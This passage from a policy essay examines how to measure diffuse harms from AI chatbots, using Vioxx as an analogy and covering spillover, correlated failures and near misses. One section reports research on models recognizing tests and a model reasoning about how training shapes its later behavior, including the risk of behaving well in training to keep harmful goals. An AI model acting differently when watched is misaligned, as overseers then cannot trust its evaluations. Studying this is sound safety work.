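| Restrict or withdraw a product | Yes | Yes | Through an order, a court or a settlement |

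The third row is the most important for diffuse harms, because a regulator can demand every document a developer has and still learn nothing about users' health if the developer never studied it. A developer that expects such demands might even prefer not to study it. The FDA had the same weakness with Vioxx, because before 2007 it could not order Merck to run a trial of the drug's heart risks.

The FDA's powers do not fill the gap. The agency regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment, and although many people use general-purpose chatbots this way, developers do not sell them for that purpose.

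### A duty of care and the problem of proof

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to test their products for child safety and publish the results. The group argues that OpenAI could probably have found the failures in ChatGPT for Teens before release if the law had required such tests. That is likely, since testers at Common Sense Media found them with scripted conversations. But such tests would not detect a change in how often teenagers became ill.

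Families could also sue a company that broke the duty, but diffuse harms are hard to prove in court. In a civil case, the person suing generally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. If a product multiplies the risk of an illness by RR and only adds new cases, the chance that it caused any one user's illness is:

(RR − 1) / RR

Some American courts have looked for a relative risk above 2, which means a more than 50 percent chance that the product caused a given plaintiff's harm. APPROVe's relative risk of 1.92 gives a 48 percent chance. A chatbot that raised the risk of depression by 20 percent would give 17 percent, so almost every lawsuit could fail this test even if the chatbot had harmed tens of thousands of people. The facts of an individual case can raise or lower the odds, and Merck still chose to pay $4.85 billion to settle Vioxx claims. But a duty of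 care would work better against diffuse harms if a regulator could enforce it using evidence about the whole population of users.

Lawsuits also work only if the company can pay. Character.AI, which faced claims that its chatbots had contributed to several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney opened the bidding for a license to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and is hiring much of its staff, so the product may remain in use after the company that families sued is gone.

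### Recalls of AI companions

In Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), Gaia Bernstein proposes treating AI companions as a public-health problem, especially for children, with recalls among the possible remedies. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers with little technical difficulty, but withdrawing one it has published for anyone to download is nearly impossible because copies will remain on other people's machines.

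A recall law would also need a standard of evidence. If regulators had to prove harm first, they might wait as long as the FDA did with Vioxx, but if they could act on any signal, they would sometimes take away a product that helped people. Losing a product can also distress its users, as it did when the AI companion Soulmate closed. Regulators could take smaller steps with AI than with a drug. They could first require a warning, then a return to an earlier version or a limit on certain features, and withdraw the product only if the harm continued. They could also try a measure in a few randomly chosen places first to see whether it helped.

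### The case against acting too quickly

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that every new technology sets off a rush to protect children, and that legislators are now reusing rules that failed for social media. The paper is from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington policy institute. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 and fears that companies will face conflicting rules that do little for safety. Ambrose opposes bans for minors, age checks for every user, time limits, and what the paper calls scapegoating sycophancy.

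Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and shootings show a clear need for effective regulation. The paper recommends better parental controls, safeguards for conversations about suicide, more research and an optional "child flag". Parents would set the flag once on a device, and it would signal to apps that the user is a minor.

The warning about lost benefits has some merit. In the Danish psychiatric notes, chatbots seemed to help almost as many patients as they might have harmed, and a ban would affect both groups. The worry about panic is also reasonable, given how publicity inflated the reports on Vioxx after its withdrawal. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company can drop voluntary measures when they get in the way of growth, and that teenagers can move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

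Ambrose's objections apply mainly to rules that restrict use. They are much weaker against rules that require measurement, because measurement would take nothing away from users and could show that a panic was unfounded. The child flag could help with measurement by giving developers a better count of their younger users, although an optional flag would miss many.

### Sharing data without handing over conversations

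Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers publish more about the effects of their products after release. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers and for outsiders who test models. That protection would help a researcher send a chatbot thousands of scripted prompts without risking a lawsuit, but it would not provide any usage data.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent. It lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including harm to users' mental health. A similar right for chatbots would let researchers choose what to study without having to negotiate it with the company, as embedded assessors must.

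The main objection is privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell an insurer. Developers could avoid much of this problem by keeping the data on their own computers and sharing only total numbers of users by age, hours of use and model version, as insurers do for Sentinel. Measuring harm would be harder, because someone would have to match accounts to patients, and many users sign up with only an email address. An independent body could do the matching for volunteers, remove their names and give researchers their hours of use and diagnoses, but not their conversations.

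## Harms that counting affected users cannot reveal

Counting illnesses among users would miss some harms even if researchers could link everyone's chatbot use to medical records. Researchers who count this way assume that one person's use does not affect anyone else, that users are harmed independently of one another, that the product behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, and that society can withstand the early cases and learn from them. These assumptions were nearly true of Vioxx, but each fails for some uses of AI.

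### Effects on people who don't use AI

A man who took Vioxx did not raise his neighbor's risk of a heart attack, so researchers could use the neighbor as a comparison. The effects of AI can spread from users to other people. A user may repeat a chatbot's false claim to friends, or an employer that receives thousands of AI-written applications may change how it hires. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys for harms as common as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The person depicted may never have used AI, and the developer's log would record only whoever made the image.

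Suppose 10 percent of people in a country would believe a certain false claim if chatbots did not exist. Half the population then starts using a chatbot that repeats the claim. Belief rises to 16 percent among users and, because users talk to other people, to 13 percent among non-users. Researchers who study vaccines face a similar problem, since vaccination also protects people who don't get the vaccine. They distinguish four effects, which Hudgens and Halloran defined formally in 2008, according to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026):

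| Effect | Comparison | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users and non-users in the same country | 16 − 13 = 3 points |
| Indirect | Non-users and people in a country without chatbots | 13 − 10 = 3 points |
| Total | Users and people in a country without chatbots | 16 − 10 = 6 points |
| Overall | The whole population and people in a country without chatbots | 14.5 − 10 = 4.5 points |

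A study that compares users with non-users measures only the direct effect. In a country of 100 million people, it would attribute 1.5 million false beliefs to the chatbot (3 percent of 50 million users), when the true number is 4.5 million.

Comparing users with non-users can even make a harmful product look beneficial, as Sobel showed in 2006. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 translators lose their jobs each year. Then half of all translators start using AI, prices fall, and the annual rate of job loss rises to 70 per 1,000 among users and 100 per 1,000 among non-users. Translators who use AI are now 30 percent less likely to lose their jobs than those who don't, although AI has raised the rate for both groups.

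Comparing two groups can also exaggerate the harm to one of them if the other has gained. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a game in which commuters choose between two identical roads. Everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the roads are equally busy. In groups of 15 AI agents and 5 people, the agents crowded onto one road and averaged 80 minutes, while the people averaged 44. The gap was 36 minutes, but the agents lost only 20 minutes compared with equal use of the roads, and the other 16 were time the people saved.

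One user's agent can also interfere with another's. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The teams did worse in every setting, partly because agents overrode each other's actions. In one setting, the single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. Researchers studying one user at a time could easily attribute such failures to that user's agent instead of to the other agents around it.

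Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, finds the same problem in the debate over teenagers' mental health. Many trials have asked people to give up social media for a few weeks and found small benefits. Critics cite these results as evidence that social media did not cause the decline since 2012. But a teenager who quits still has friends who use it, and may miss out on their plans or be affected by their distress. Felton concludes only that these trials cannot rule out that social media caused the decline.

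He recommends trials that randomly assign whole groups of people, and suggests using them to study widespread access to generative AI. Such trials need many more participants, because people in the same group tend to resemble each other. If each group has m members and the correlation between members' outcomes is ρ, the required number of people rises by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For schools of 1,000 pupils and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. Even a very large trial of this kind would miss effects that cross school boundaries. For example, if AI changed a national job market, it would affect every school in the country.

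Researchers can test for spillover, and they do not always find it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which some patients used a chatbot to prepare for seeing a doctor. The researchers found no effect on the same doctors' other patients. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that effects could spread between users in a video-platform experiment because the recommendation software learns from all users together. But the experiment changed only about 0.25 percent of daily recommendations for 10 percent of users, so any spillover was probably small.

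### When one fault reaches everyone

The confidence intervals for Vioxx relied on the assumption that one patient's heart attack did not make another's more likely. That was reasonable, because patients had different arteries and started the drug at different times. The assumption may not hold for chatbot users, because millions of them share the same model and a developer can replace it for all of them within days.

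Suppose ten million people use a product, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm per year. If the harms are independent, about 10,000 people will be harmed each year, and the number will nearly always fall between 9,800 and 10,200. Now suppose instead that a single fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of harming all ten million. The average is still 10,000 a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000, researchers would count no cases.

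A fault shared by every copy of a model is easier to detect if it shows immediately, as with the overly agreeable GPT-4o update. A developer can also limit the damage by releasing the model to 1 percent of users first. But a limited release doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until some unusual event affects every copy at once.

The road game shows how such an event might happen. In another version, Ezaki and colleagues ran 50 agents on the same small GPT model. When a daily message named the less crowded road, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would probably switch to that road, about 96 percent of the agents ended up on the other one, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did, even after 100 rounds. Groups of people who got the same warning stayed close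 to an even split between the two roads.

This extreme result depended on the model. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road, and neither did the GPT agents when the researchers turned on reasoning mode. The experiment is good evidence that identical agents can fail together, but it provides little evidence of how often they do so outside a game.

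*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a case that a tally of individual agents' choices would miss. Groups of nine agents sent requests to two services with limited capacity. The researchers gave the agents in a group either the same number or different numbers to use in choosing a service. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the number of jobs the groups completed differed markedly.

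### Models that recognize tests

A Vioxx tablet was chemically the same in a clinical trial as at home, but AI models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

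A model that recognizes a test seldom shows it in its answers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations in all six models they examined, though some of that difference may reflect the style of test questions. In an honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had recognized a test. Someone who looked for such signs only in the text could badly underestimate how often models recognize tests.

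Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering the internal signal changed safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little or no effect. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that it should follow dangerous instructions, which would make it look worse than it is. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

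Some models also reason about their own training. Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally considered, without prompting, whether a bad action now would make similar actions more likely after training. The goals it was protecting appeared to match what its developer wanted, but a model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals. Højmark and Newman suspect this reasoning developed from the model's attempts to work out what training would reward, and urge developers to disclose such reasoning when they find it.

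Studying real use avoids part of this problem, because real conversations are not tests. But many estimates of harm to users combine usage figures with test results. Suppose two models each give a bad answer in 10 percent of real conversations but never when they recognize a test. If the older model recognizes half of its tests and the newer one 80 percent, their measured failure rates will be 5 percent and 2 percent. The newer model will seem safer, although users are no better off. There is no evidence that this explains the improvement in OpenAI's grades for its models, but anyone who relies on such a trend should check for this effect.

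### What a clean record can prove

Drug surveillance cannot detect a harm until some people have suffered it. With Vioxx, the decisive evidence was the extra heart attacks and strokes in the APPROVe trial. Regulators accept early cases because the evidence from them helps protect everyone else. That reasoning fails if the first case could be a catastrophe, such as an AI system helping someone release a dangerous virus.

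A record with no catastrophes is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of disaster in each use is p, the chance of getting through n independent uses without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 3 percent limit for the 100-patient trial of Google's medical chatbot.

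Suppose AI agents have completed a billion tasks without a disaster. The rule of three puts the disaster rate at no more than 3 per billion tasks. That limit allows an average of three disasters next year if the agents complete another billion tasks, and 30 if they complete ten billion. To bring the limit for next year down to an average of 0.01 disasters, a developer's agents would need to have already completed, without a disaster, 300 times as many tasks as it expects them to complete next year.

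The rule also assumes that the tasks are independent. If a hidden fault would affect every copy of a model, a billion tasks under similar conditions may amount to little more than one trial. A developer that had released 20 versions without a disaster might do better to set n at 20, which gives an upper limit of 15 percent on the risk per version. The true risk could be far lower, and although the clean record cannot show this, evidence about how a model works or what it can do might.

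### Counting near misses

One reply is that regulators can count the smaller failures that come before a disaster instead of waiting for the disaster itself. Aviation authorities, for example, collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are more common than crashes, so a change in their rate shows up much sooner.

But it is hard to turn that count into a risk of disaster. Suppose one agent task in 10,000 produces a near miss, such as an agent nearly shutting down a hospital's computers. A million tasks would produce about 100 near misses, enough to estimate their rate to within about 20 percent. The risk of disaster also depends on how often a near miss becomes one:

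disasters per task = near misses per task × disasters per near miss

If none of the 100 near misses led to a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 percent for the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster. Multiplying that by the near-miss rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 3 per million, the same limit researchers would get from a million tasks without a disaster if they ignored near misses. Counting near misses improves the estimate only if researchers have other evidence of how often near misses turn into disasters.

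*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of whether small failures track harm. The researchers compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the other, they built a news recommender. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal, and the agents could not meet both.

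Another Claude model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Srinivasan and colleagues then calculated how much of the single agent's lead in safety these three behaviors could explain:

| | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score | Share of sepsis patients caught | Share of recommended articles that were not misinformation |
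| Single agent's lead over the team | 24 points | 12 points |
| Lead after accounting for the three behaviors | 4 points | 10 points |
| Share of the lead explained | 84 percent | 16 percent, not statistically significant |
| Team runs in which an agent noticed harm | 27 percent | 7 percent |

In the sepsis task, skipped checks and ignored problems were good warning signs. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the program, so nobody found out that the whole program was sending sick patients home. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program raised the team's score by 26 points, mostly through the same three behaviors. In the recommender task, a monitor that counted skipped checks would have missed most of the difference.

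Even the sepsis result may overstate how well such a monitor would work. The researchers told the Claude model each program's final score before it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. They also did not assign the three behaviors at random, so they caution that the 84 percent is not a causal estimate.

Safety also sometimes changed while the warning signs barely did. When the manager first wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, the sepsis score rose by 15 points, but the three behaviors explained only 6 percent of the gain. The number of problems agents notice is also ambiguous, because it can rise when agents check more carefully or when their programs get worse. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, no ordinary team noticed any harm in the recommender task, yet those teams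 scored within 3 points of the single agent. In the sepsis task, teams using the same model scored 59 points below the single agent.

A developer could quickly count skipped checks in the logs of real agent teams. To learn whether the count correlates with harm in a particular kind of work, the developer would also have to measure harm in a sample of runs. It could not do this for a disaster that has never happened.
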